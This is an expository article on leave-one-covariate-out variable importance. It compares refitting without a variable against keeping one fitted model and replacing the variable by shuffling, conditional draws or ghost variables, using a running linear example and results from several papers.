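# Leave-one-covariate-out variable importance: the cost of refitting and the fairness of comparing nested models

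## Removing a variable, refitting and comparing errors

A measure of variable importance expresses how much one input variable, or covariate, contributes to predicting an outcome. One of the simplest is the increase in prediction error when the model is refitted without that variable. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) named this approach leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, though it had been in use long before then.

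Suppose we want to predict an outcome Y, such as the number of bicycles rented in a city on a given day, from inputs X = (X₁, …, Xₚ), such as the temperature, the wind speed and whether the day is a holiday. A training procedure (linear regression, a random forest, a neural network) uses past cases, called the training data, to produce a fitted model, which is a function f that turns inputs into a predicted outcome. Squared-error loss scores each prediction by (Y − f(X))², so an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1. A flexible model can fit the training data almost exactly, so its error there can be far lower than its error on new cases. The analyst therefore measures the test error, which is the average loss on separate test data.

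LOCO uses a full model, trained on all the inputs, and a reduced model, which the analyst refits by deleting one variable's column and running the same training procedure on the same cases. The two models are nested, meaning that the reduced model is a special case of the full one. In linear regression, the reduced model is the full model with the deleted variable's coefficient fixed at zero. More generally, any function of the remaining inputs is also a function of all the inputs that ignores the deleted variable. Nesting concerns the functions each model can represent. The two fitted functions usually differ by more than the deleted variable's contribution, because refitting also changes the remaining coefficients or weights.

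Write f for the full model, g for the reduced model and m for the number of test cases. Then

LOCO importance = (1/m) Σ [ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² − (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² ],

which is the test error of the reduced model minus the test error of the full model. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) has the same formula for a general loss. Both models predict the same test cases, so every case supplies its own difference, and the spread of those differences shows how precise the average is. Lei and colleagues worked with absolute errors, and suggested the median difference as the more stable summary.

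A variable's importance can be negative. The textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, which describes the same method under another name, applies it to a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Temperature and the previous number of rentals have the highest importance. The holiday variable has negative importance because the forest refitted without it predicted the test days better.

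Lei and colleagues simulated a harder case, with 200 observations of 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. On half of the observations they fitted the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It kept the five real variables and 12 irrelevant ones. They then refitted the lasso 17 times, leaving out one of these variables each time, and used the other half of the observations to compute a confidence interval for the median rise in error for each omission. The intervals for the five real variables were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero.

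Using the same training procedure for a reduced model can mean either retuning its settings, such as the strength of the lasso's penalty, or reusing those chosen for the full model. Lei and colleagues retuned the penalty for every reduced model. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tuned once with all the inputs and reused the settings to save computing, but they warn that settings suited to the full model may not suit a reduced one. The choice depends on what the importance score is meant to describe. According to the textbook chapter, reusing the settings keeps the exercise closer to the original model, while retuning reveals more about how the inputs relate to the outcome.

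### One name, three quantities

Writers use "LOCO importance" to mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about the method comes from confusing them.

The most abstract definition of importance does not depend on any fitted model or algorithm. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs, E(Y | X). This average is a property of the population, and a procedure trained on finite data can't be expected to match it exactly. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) define a variable's importance as the predictive performance lost in going from the best predictor with all the inputs to the best predictor without that variable. This population importance cannot be negative, because the best predictor with all the inputs can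 ignore any one of them.

A small example makes this concrete, and it will serve for the rest of the discussion. Let

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,

where X₁, X₂ and the noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise is independent of both inputs, and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.8. With both inputs at hand, the best prediction is X₁ + X₂. Only the noise remains, so the best possible error is 1.

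When X₁ is removed, X₂ still carries information about it. The best prediction of X₁ from X₂ is 0.8X₂, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 unexplained. The best prediction of Y from X₂ alone is therefore X₂ + 0.8X₂ = 1.8X₂. Its mean squared error is the noise variance plus the unexplained variance of X₁, or 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. The population importance of X₁ is the increase in error, 1.36 − 1 = 0.36.

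*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives a general rule for linear models that leads to the same number. A variable's population importance equals its squared coefficient times the variance in it that the other inputs leave unexplained. Here that is 1² × 0.36. If the two inputs were independent, the importance would be 1. The paper also relates the measure to R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. The variance of Y in the example is 4.6, so dropping X₁ lowers the best attainable R² by 0.36/4.6, or about 0.08.

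Population importance measures how much a variable can add to prediction, regardless of the algorithm used. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend it for deciding whether another measurement is worth collecting, given the data already on record. Williamson and colleagues point out that a highly predictive variable can look unimportant only because a particular algorithm makes little use of it.

An analyst with real data has no access to the best predictors, only to two fitted models. The expected difference between their errors on new cases is the variable's importance to those two models. Suppose that one training sample for the example yields a full model of 0.9X₁ + 1.15X₂ and a reduced model of 1.75X₂. Over an endless supply of test cases their errors would be 1.0085 and 1.3625, which puts the importance of X₁ to this pair at 0.354. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic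 variable importance*, give an exact identity for the gap between this figure and 0.36. Call the amount by which a model's error exceeds the best possible error from the same inputs its excess error. Then, under squared error,

importance to the fitted pair − population importance = excess error of the reduced model − excess error of the full model.

In the example, the difference is 0.0025 − 0.0085 = −0.006. Two poor models can give a nearly correct importance if their errors exceed their own optimums by the same amount, but the estimate is off when one model is further from its optimum than the other.

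In *LOCO*, a talk on the method, Tibshirani (2018) describes this quantity as the variable's importance "to our algorithm's estimates" on one particular training half. It suits an analyst who is about to use a particular model. It is also the easiest of the three to estimate, because once the two models are fixed, the estimate is a simple average over the test cases, with an ordinary confidence interval. Lei and colleagues defined their measure this way, conditional on the training half. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026), a recent method for ensembles, likewise starts from a trained black-box model and measures what a feature adds to it.

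Draw a new training sample, fit both models again, and the difference in error changes. Its average over all training samples of size n is the variable's importance to the training procedure. Tibshirani's wording for this one is how important the variable is to "our algorithm run on n₁ samples", and his slide adds: "These are not the same!" Here the sample size is part of the definition. If the analyst fits the example by least squares without an intercept, standard theory gives the average difference as

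1.36 × (1 + 1/(n − 2)) − (1 + 2/(n − 3)).

This is about 0.24 with 10 training cases and 0.35 with 100, and approaches 0.36 as n grows. The fractions are the estimation penalties, the extra test error each model has because its coefficients are estimated from limited data.

A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about a method, or to plan further studies of about the same size, needs a variable's average importance across training sets of that size. This is much harder to determine than its importance for one pair of fitted models. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and fits on the rest, aims to estimate a procedure's average performance. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) identifies its target as the expected error at the training size used inside the cross-validation. But the estimate doesn't come with a guarantee of accuracy. Luo and Barber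 (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, prove that no test that treats the procedure as a black box can be very informative about its average performance at training size n unless the available data are many times larger than n. They prove similar limits for comparing two procedures, which include fitting with and without a variable. They also note that a single held-out test set provides information only about the fitted models.

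The labels vary from paper to paper. In *xplainfi*, a software package for importance measures, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe measures as targeting the model, the learner or the data-generating process. Zhao and Williamson call importance to a fitted model "extrinsic" and population importance "intrinsic".

The three values in the example are close together because least squares suits a linear relationship, but they can be far apart. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated outcomes that depended only on products of pairs of inputs, ranked the variables by LOCO importance, and selected as many of the top-ranked variables as the formula contained. With boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) or tabular foundation models (pretrained networks that read the training cases as context), on average about 80% of the selected variables were in the formula, compared with 37% for the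 elastic net, a relative of the lasso that can represent only straight-line effects. The variables were just as informative in the population, but a linear procedure could hardly use them, so removing them barely increased its error.

A single run of LOCO estimates a variable's importance to the two fitted models, full and reduced. Treating this estimate as population importance requires a further assumption. Zhao and Williamson show that in large samples the same confidence interval is valid for both if each model approaches its best possible predictor faster than n^(−1/4) and the population importance is above zero. Test data cannot settle whether these conditions hold, because they measure a model's total error but not how much of it no model could have avoided.

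### The two complaints

The first complaint against LOCO is that it takes a lot of computation, because the analyst has to refit the model for every variable. With 100 inputs, that means 101 fits, including the full model. Burk and colleagues recommend several refits per variable when training involves chance, as it does when a neural network starts from random weights, and this multiplies the number of refits.

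The second objection is that the models being compared have different numbers of variables, so a difference in their errors may reflect more than the loss of one variable. In the example, the full model has two coefficients and the reduced model has one. Removing X₁ changes the coefficient on X₂ from about 1 to about 1.8. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) raises both objections, saying that retraining is computationally expensive and yields "an entirely different model, raising concerns about comparability".

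The objection that refitting takes too much computation is separate from the objection that comparing nested models is unfair, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, an analyst could replace the variable with a shuffled copy and then refit. The two models would have the same number of inputs, but refitting would take as much computation as before.

Researchers respond to these objections in three ways. Defenders of refitting accept the extra computation and consider refitting the right way to find out how well one can predict without the variable. Others keep a single fitted model and replace the variable's values in the test data, either by shuffling them (permutation importance) or by substituting a prediction from the other inputs (a ghost variable). A third group uses classical significance tests for nested regressions, such as the F-test.

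## The case for refitting without the variable

Defenders of refitting start from the decision that an importance score should inform. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a particular biomarker is necessary for the best possible prediction of a disease. The hospital would train a new model on the remaining biomarkers if it stopped measuring this one, rather than keep using the old model with one input blank. The new model would recover whatever information the remaining biomarkers share with the missing one. The loss is the accuracy that the new model cannot recover, and defenders hold that measuring this loss requires training that model.

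In the running example, suppose the analyst keeps the best full model, X₁ + X₂, but replaces every value of X₁ with its average, 0. The prediction is then just X₂, and the squared error rises from 1 to 2. If the analyst refits instead, the coefficient on X₂ goes from 1 to 1.8 and the error rises only to 1.36. An analyst who never had X₁ would have trained on X₂ alone and arrived at 1.8X₂, so an error of 2 overstates how much accuracy is lost without X₁.

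For the same reason, defenders do not see the changed coefficient as a flaw in the comparison. The increase from 1 to 1.8 reflects how much X₂ can stand in for X₁, and a measure of what X₁ adds has to account for that. But the argument depends on the question being asked. A bank that must explain why its current model rejected an applicant needs to know how that model uses the applicant's income, and a second model trained without income cannot show this.

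### From a split sample to an exact interval

Lei and colleagues turned the argument into a measurement with a statistical guarantee. They divide the cases at random into two halves and fit both the full model f and the reduced model g on the first half. For every case in the second half, they compute the excess error |y − g(x)| − |y − f(x)|. They report the median excess error, with a confidence interval from a sign test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

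Both models are fitted on the first half of the data, so they are fixed when evaluated on the second half, and the excess errors there are independent draws from one distribution. Each draw has a 50% chance of falling below the median of that distribution, whatever its shape. The number of draws below the median, which the sign test counts, therefore behaves like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 100 held-out cases, that number is between 40 and 60 with probability 96.5%, so the interval from the 40th-smallest to the 61st-smallest excess error contains the true median with the same probability. The calculation is exact at any sample size. It requires no assumptions about the model, only independent cases and a continuous distribution of excess errors.

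The Wilcoxon test also uses the sizes of the excess errors and often gives narrower intervals, but it requires their distribution to be symmetric, which isn't guaranteed for differences between two absolute errors. Lei and colleagues nevertheless used a Wilcoxon test for the 17 variables in their lasso simulation. They computed each interval at a level of 1 − 0.1/17, or about 99.4%, to have 90% confidence in all the intervals jointly.

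They suggest the median partly because an interval for the mean requires errors with a finite mean and variance. But the median can miss a variable that matters only occasionally. A holiday indicator may improve predictions a great deal on ten days of the year and hardly change them on the others. Its median excess error is then close to zero even if its mean is not.

A second measure in the same paper can detect such local effects. It uses conformal prediction, which turns any fitted model into a band that contains a new outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever the distribution of the data. For a given case, the analyst computes the excess error for every outcome inside the band, and the range of the results is an interval for the excess error on that case. If the actual outcome is in the band, the intervals for all the variables are correct at once, so the analyst doesn't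 need to correct for testing many of them. The 90% coverage is an average over cases and can be lower at a particular input value.

Lei and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated cases with six inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1. The first input affected the outcome only when negative, the second on both sides of zero, and the third only when positive. The last three had no effect. Many of the intervals for the first three inputs were entirely above zero, in exactly the regions where the input had a strong effect. Every interval for the last three contained zero.

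Tibshirani, a co-author of the paper, later sorted LOCO's properties into "the good, the bad, and the ugly". One of the good ones is that the intervals remain valid for variables the analyst picked by looking at the first half of the data, such as the 17 that the lasso kept. Another is precision, for which he cites a 2016 result by Rinaldo and colleagues that the intervals' length is of order √(log(sn)/n) for s selected variables and n cases. Quadrupling the data roughly halves their length, while testing more variables widens them only slowly.

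The measure is hard to interpret because a median difference in absolute error has no intuitive scale, so Tibshirani suggests dividing it by the outcome's median absolute deviation, a measure of the outcome's typical spread. The results also depend on the algorithm. In the talk's simulation, again with five real variables out of 500, the lasso selected 21 variables, including all five real ones. A sparse additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input, selected eight, also including all five. The 20 variables examined with a random forest included only three of the real ones. One remedy is to choose the algorithm by cross-validation as part of the training procedure. When Tibshirani did this with the three algorithms, the procedure selected the same 21 variables as the lasso.

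The ratio of training to test cases also matters, because a variable's average importance changes with the number of training cases. Using more cases for training brings the models closer to the best possible ones, but it leaves fewer for testing, which widens the interval.

The interval applies only to one pair of fitted models. Repeating the split does not solve this, because each repetition gives an interval for a different pair and there is no clear way to combine them. In 2018 Tibshirani called distribution-free inference about the average over training halves an open problem, and Luo and Barber's later impossibility results suggest that it has no general solution unless the data are very plentiful.

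### A target that does not depend on the algorithm

Williamson and colleagues address the dependence on the algorithm by estimating population importance. The two fitted models only estimate the best predictors with and without the variable, so the analyst can use a different algorithm for each, as long as both estimates are good. The framework also covers groups of variables and other performance measures, such as classification accuracy.

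There is an obvious worry about this plan. Flexible algorithms approach the best predictor slowly, more slowly than an average over n cases approaches its true value. In many statistical problems that slowness biases the final estimate unless the analyst adds a correction. Here no correction is necessary, because the best predictor is at the minimum of the expected error, and near a minimum the error hardly changes. Under squared error, for any model f and the best predictor f₀,

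E(Y − f(X))² = E(Y − f₀(X))² + E(f(X) − f₀(X))².

The cross term is zero because Y − f₀(X) averages zero at every value of the inputs. If a model's predictions differ from the best ones by δ (in root mean square), its excess error is δ², a second-order effect that is much smaller than δ when δ is small. The fitted full model in the running example, 0.9X₁ + 1.15X₂, differs from the best predictor by about 0.09, so its excess error is only 0.0085.

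The average of n independent values has a random error proportional to n^(−1/2), which is 0.01 when n is 10,000. If δ² shrinks faster than this error, it eventually becomes negligible by comparison, and the ordinary confidence interval is correct in large samples. So δ must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, a model that converges at the rate n^(−1/3) has a δ² of about 0.002 at n = 10,000, well below 0.01. At the rate n^(−1/5), δ² is about 0.025, which is already larger than the error, and the ratio of δ² to the error grows with n.

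A correctly specified linear regression easily meets the condition because it converges at n^(−1/2), but flexible methods may not. In the standard theory, the best rate that any method can guarantee for a function of d inputs with k derivatives is n^(−k/(2k + d)), which is faster than n^(−1/4) only if k is greater than d/2. With 20 inputs, the function would need more than ten derivatives. Real problems often have a simpler structure that an algorithm can use, such as a sum of effects of single inputs, but the analyst has to assume that the structure is there.

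Suppose that both models meet the condition and that the importance is above zero. Then the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, and its variance comes straight from the paired differences. Write dᵢ for the reduced model's squared error on case i minus the full model's. The 95% confidence interval is

mean(d) ± 1.96 × SD(d)/√n.

With the best predictors in the running example, the differences have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 1.30, so 1,000 cases give an interval of about 0.36 ± 0.08. Williamson and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, this estimate is efficient, meaning that its large-sample variance is as low as possible without further assumptions about the population. When the importance is zero, the two best predictors are the same, so the leading term of the variance is also zero and the interval is no longer reliable.

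To use the data fully, they recommend cross-fitting. The analyst fits and compares the two models by cross-validation, so every case is used for testing once. Their simulations, with a yes-or-no outcome and between 100 and 4,000 cases, show that separate test data are essential for flexible algorithms. When the same cases were used for fitting and testing, the 95% intervals had less than 95% coverage for random forests and for the Super Learner, a weighted combination of several algorithms. With cross-fitting, coverage approached 95% for every algorithm as the sample grew. Adding many irrelevant inputs increased the bias and lowered the coverage in small samples, but these problems diminished in larger ones.

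The paper also applies the method to an antibody against HIV, using data on the amino acids in the outer protein of 611 laboratory-made viruses to predict whether the antibody neutralizes a given virus. The most important of 13 groups of features included the sites where the virus attaches to human cells (p = 7 × 10⁻⁹) and the sites where the antibody binds (p = 8 × 10⁻⁹). The first finding agrees with laboratory experiments in which changes at the attachment sites altered the virus's sensitivity. But the reduced model contained only the geographic region of the infected person, and the full model added one group to it. The p-values therefore reflect what each group adds to geography, rather than what a model with all 13 groups would lose without it.

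*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts this framework's theorem on cross-fitting to a new importance measure, and *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) applies the framework's definition of importance to yes-or-no outcomes.

### What a non-zero value implies about dependence

Scientists often want to know whether a variable carries any information about the outcome that the other inputs lack, which would make the variable and the outcome conditionally dependent given those inputs. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero LOCO importance implies conditional dependence, provided that the full and reduced models are each the best possible predictor from their inputs. The result holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the model assigned to the outcome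 that occurred.

Under cross-entropy, zero importance implies that the outcome does not depend on the variable once the other covariates are known. The best prediction is the outcome's whole probability distribution given the covariates, so leaving out a variable that changes this distribution makes the best attainable loss worse. The implication fails under squared error, where the best prediction is an average, because a variable that changes the spread of the outcome but not its average has zero importance.

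The proviso about best possible predictors is demanding, and Ewald and colleagues concede that it is virtually impossible to be certain that a model meets it. They are less careful in their own application. They fit a random forest with default settings to 731 days of bicycle rentals and conclude from its LOCO values that at least six variables, including wind speed and the day of the week, are conditionally associated with the number of rentals. But a forest refitted without an irrelevant variable will almost always have a slightly different test error. A non-zero difference between two imperfect models is evidence of dependence only if it is larger than model error and sampling noise could produce.

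A simulation in the same paper illustrates the opposite risk. The outcome is X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise, and X₄ is a noisy copy of another input, X₃. Ewald and colleagues write that only X₅ is conditionally associated with the outcome, and they count LOCO as successful because it identifies X₅. But X₄ is also conditionally associated with the outcome, because it is in the formula and X₃ does not determine it exactly. If the noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.1, as the reported test error implies, the population importance is 2.01 for X₅ and 0.02 for X₄. The importance of X₄ would be barely visible on a chart scaled to the largest value, even though losing X₄ would triple the best attainable squared error, from 0.01 to 0.03.

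### Removing pixels and retraining image networks

The argument for refitting has also been made in image recognition, where researchers use saliency methods to score each pixel by its importance to a network's decision. To check the scores, they used to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the trained network's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the altered pictures are unlike anything in the network's training data, so accuracy may fall even if the missing pixels contained little information.

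Their alternative was remove and retrain, or ROAR. In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the saliency method is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are removed. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting.

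On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, networks reached 76.68% accuracy with intact images. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images. Three common saliency methods had seemed to work well without retraining, but with it they did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two others, which combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than chance.

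A small simulation in the same paper is closer to LOCO. Only four of 16 inputs carried information about the outcome, and Hooker and colleagues removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it fell only once they began removing the informative inputs. They note as a limitation that accuracy may not fall until the last of several redundant inputs is removed.

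Unlike LOCO, ROAR removes different pixels from each image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the pattern of removed pixels, called the mask, can therefore reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency method marks the object for removal, and a retrained network can then tell the side from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad score. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

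This objection does not apply to LOCO on tabular data. LOCO deletes the same column from every case, so the pattern of deletion is constant and contains no information about the outcome.

For images, Rong and colleagues proposed filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect and the image look more natural. With these images, retraining made little difference to the ranking of saliency methods. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. They therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting method remove and debias, or ROAD. Evaluating one saliency method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. The finding supports the original view that unnatural inputs were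 the problem, but weakens the case for retraining to solve it.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) also criticize both benchmarks in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred the saliency maps before using them. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it cannot add information about it, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. This is probably because blurring makes the masks more compact. On photographs of birds, retrained networks kept 71% accuracy after losing half of the pixels at random, but only 28% after losing half in a single random block. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so compact masks may explain part of those methods' success.

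Later work has tried to keep the inputs natural without retraining for every saliency method. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a network once on images with random parts removed, then use it to test all the methods. They never remove more of an image in testing than they did in fine-tuning. When they degraded good explanations by known amounts, their scores recovered the correct order better than earlier benchmarks did. ROAD also remains in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores on ImageNet to limit leakage from the mask.

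## The case for keeping one fitted model and replacing the variable

A lender that scores credit applications with a trained model may have to show a regulator how much the model relies on the applicant's age. Refitting the model without age cannot show this, because correlated inputs, such as the length of the credit history, may supply much of the same information. The analyst can instead keep the fitted model, replace the applicants' ages in the test data with other values, and measure how much the error rises.

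*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) cites the textbook author Christoph Molnar on retraining. In Molnar's view, a method that retrains describes the training algorithm and how it responds when the inputs change, rather than explaining one particular model.

Replacement can also take much less computation than refitting. With 100 inputs, the simplest replacement requires one fit and 101 rounds of prediction instead of 101 fits. The errors before and after replacement also come from the same function with the same number of inputs. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, point out that two separate training runs can end at different solutions with different errors. That difference affects LOCO importance but not a comparison within one model.

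### Permutation importance and model reliance

Leo Breiman introduced the best-known replacement method in 2001, for random forests. The analyst computes the model's test error, shuffles one variable's values among the test cases and computes the error again. The increase in error is the variable's permutation importance. Shuffling preserves the variable's distribution but removes its association with the outcome and the other inputs. Breiman tested each tree on the cases left out of its training sample, so the forest needed no separate test set.

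Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against the method but acknowledge why people like it. It is cheap, works with any model, has no settings to tune and gives stable results because it relies only on averages. (This is Giles Hooker, not the Hooker of the ROAR benchmark.)

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici developed the idea further in 2019 under the name model reliance. They divide the error after the replacement by the original error, whereas Breiman subtracted the original error, and they average over all possible shuffles. They also considered that several models can predict about equally well while using a variable very differently. In the running example, the models 0.63X₁ + 1.30X₂ and 1.37X₁ + 0.70X₂ both have an error of about 1.05, but shuffling X₁ raises the error by 0.96 in the first and 3.40 in the second. LOCO gives X₁ the same importance for both because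 it compares them with the same best reduced model, which has an error of 1.36. Someone who has to explain one of these two models needs the importance of X₁ in that model, which shuffling measures.

Fisher and colleagues call the range of model reliance over all nearly optimal models "model class reliance". Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, point to a third measure in the same work, algorithm reliance, which describes a training procedure and is closer to LOCO. Fisher and colleagues derived bounds for model reliance and model class reliance, but not for algorithm reliance.

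### What each replacement gives in the example

Shuffling is only one way to replace a variable, and the choice makes a large difference. Take the best full model of the running example, X₁ + X₂, and put some other value R in place of X₁. The prediction error is then the noise plus X₁ − R. If R carries no information about the noise, the mean squared error is

1 + E(X₁ − R)².

The original error was 1, so the importance of X₁ is the average squared distance between the variable and its replacement.

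With shuffling, R is another case's value. It is independent of X₁ and also has variance 1, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. With mean substitution, R is always 0, so the distance is the variance of X₁, which is 1.

The analyst can also draw R at random from the distribution of X₁ given X₂, which is normal with mean 0.8X₂ and variance 0.36. X₁ and R then each equal 0.8X₂ plus an independent residual, so their difference has variance 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. A ghost variable uses the prediction 0.8X₂ without adding a random residual, so its difference from X₁ is only the residual of X₁, which has variance 0.36.

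| What the model receives in place of X₁ | Rise in error | What the analyst must estimate besides the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | 2 | Nothing |
| The average | 1 | The average of X₁ |
| A random draw given X₂ | 0.72 | The distribution of X₁ given X₂ |
| The ghost variable | 0.36 | The average of X₁ given X₂ |
| Nothing: the analyst refits | 0.36 | A new model of Y from X₂ |

Replacing a variable with random values gives twice the importance score of replacing it with the corresponding average, because the random values add noise. Removing the residual of X₁ raises the error by 0.36, and substituting an unrelated residual raises it by another 0.36. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that the factor of two holds under squared error for any model that predicts perfectly, both for shuffling and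 for draws conditional on the other inputs.

Halving the results removes the extra noise, but only one of them then equals the refitted value. Half of 0.72 is 0.36, the population importance, while half of 2 is 1, the importance X₁ would have if it were independent of X₂. The factor of two is easy to overlook. Hooker and Mentch's paper, published in 2021 with Zhou as a third author, included a theorem stating that dropping a variable and permuting it conditionally give the same importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues corrected this. They also show that averaging the model's predictions over k random draws for each case before computing the error gives (1 + 1/k) times the population importance. In the example, this is 0.72 with one draw and 0.396 with ten.

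The ghost variable matches refitting without any correction because both give the same prediction. When 0.8X₂ replaces X₁, the full model X₁ + X₂ predicts 0.8X₂ + X₂ = 1.8X₂, which is the best prediction from X₂ alone. Refitting also gives 1.8X₂, but by changing the coefficient of X₂ rather than replacing X₁. In linear regression, the ghost variable is therefore also closely related to the F-statistic.

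### Predictions where there are no data

The main criticism of shuffling is that it creates impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. If the analyst shuffles the pregnancy column, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men.

Less extreme versions of this occur whenever inputs are correlated. In the running example, X₁ and X₂ differ by more than 1.9 in only 0.3% of real cases, but in 18% of cases after shuffling. The training data contain almost no such cases, so the predictions for them depend on how the algorithm extrapolates.

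Hooker and Mentch simulated the consequences using an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the inputs ranged from 0 to 1 and were independent, except that the first two had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 data sets with 2,000 cases, they fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

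When all the inputs were independent, the three algorithms agreed on the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked the first two inputs above the three other inputs that had the same coefficient as them, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly. It uses the same coefficients everywhere, so it extrapolates without error when the true relationship is linear.

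More data reduced the bias but did not always remove it. In a second simulation, the first two inputs had coefficients of only 0.8, so their average rank, counting from the least important, should have been 4. As the sample grew, the average rank fell to 4 when correlations were low, but it was still at least 5 with 5,000 cases when correlations were high. Most of these scores came from shuffling the training data, which is not a sound way to measure test error, but Breiman's version with left-out cases was biased in the same direction.

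A smaller simulation shows how the bias arises. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome depended only on the first. The forest's predictions hardly changed with the second input where there were data, but they changed a great deal in the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low. Each tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average training outcome in each. A rectangle that covers an empty corner has to extend to the data on one side or the other, and predicts from those data. Some trees therefore predict from cases with a very different value of the first input. Shuffling the second input moves many cases into these corners, so that input appears to matter even though the outcome doesn't depend on it.

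This also weakens the argument that the fitted model is the thing to explain. The forest's behaviour in regions without data is part of the model, but it doesn't affect predictions for applicants or patients whose inputs never fall there. Hooker and Mentch recommend either refitting the model, without the variable or with a shuffled copy of it, or shuffling the variable in a way that preserves the relationships among the inputs.

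Mean substitution has the same weakness, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues note in their comparison of importance measures. When X₂ is 2 in the running example, X₁ averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so its overall mean of 0 would be a very unusual value.

The same comparison shows that shuffling can identify null variables in principle, even though it exaggerates the importance of others. The best possible predictor does not depend on a null variable, so shuffling that variable cannot change the predictions, whatever the correlations. If a fitted model's dependence on null variables vanishes as the training data grow, their permutation importance goes to zero too. But the predictions of Hooker and Mentch's forests still depended on the irrelevant input outside the region with data, and no amount of test data would have corrected that.

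### Shuffling only what the other inputs cannot predict

Shuffling can also mislead for reasons other than extrapolation. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion prove that correlated null variables can receive a non-zero permutation importance even when both the true relationship and the fitted model are linear.

If the running example is changed so that Y = X₂ + noise, X₁ becomes a null variable. Training might then give the model 0.1X₁ + 0.92X₂, whose coefficient is too high on X₁ and too low on X₂. These mistakes largely cancel because the two inputs usually move together, so the model's error is only 0.0036 above the best possible. Shuffling X₁ stops the mistakes from cancelling and raises this excess to 0.0164. The permutation importance of X₁ is therefore 0.0128, however many test cases the analyst collects.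 With enough of them, this importance will be statistically significant even though X₁ is null.

Drawing the replacement value at random given the other inputs avoids this. If X₁ is a null variable, replacing it with a draw from its distribution given X₂ leaves the distribution of the test cases unchanged, so on average any model has the same error on the altered cases as on the originals. In the example, the excess stays at 0.0036 and the importance is exactly zero.

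Chamma and colleagues obtain such draws by conditional permutation. They train a random forest to predict the variable from the other inputs and subtract its predictions from the actual values to get residuals. They then shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them back to the predictions. Suppose a case has X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 1.1, and the forest predicts 0.8 for X₁, so the residual is 0.3. If the case receives a residual of −0.5 from another case, its new value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The analyst runs the full model on the altered data, measures the increase in error, and averages it over several shuffles.

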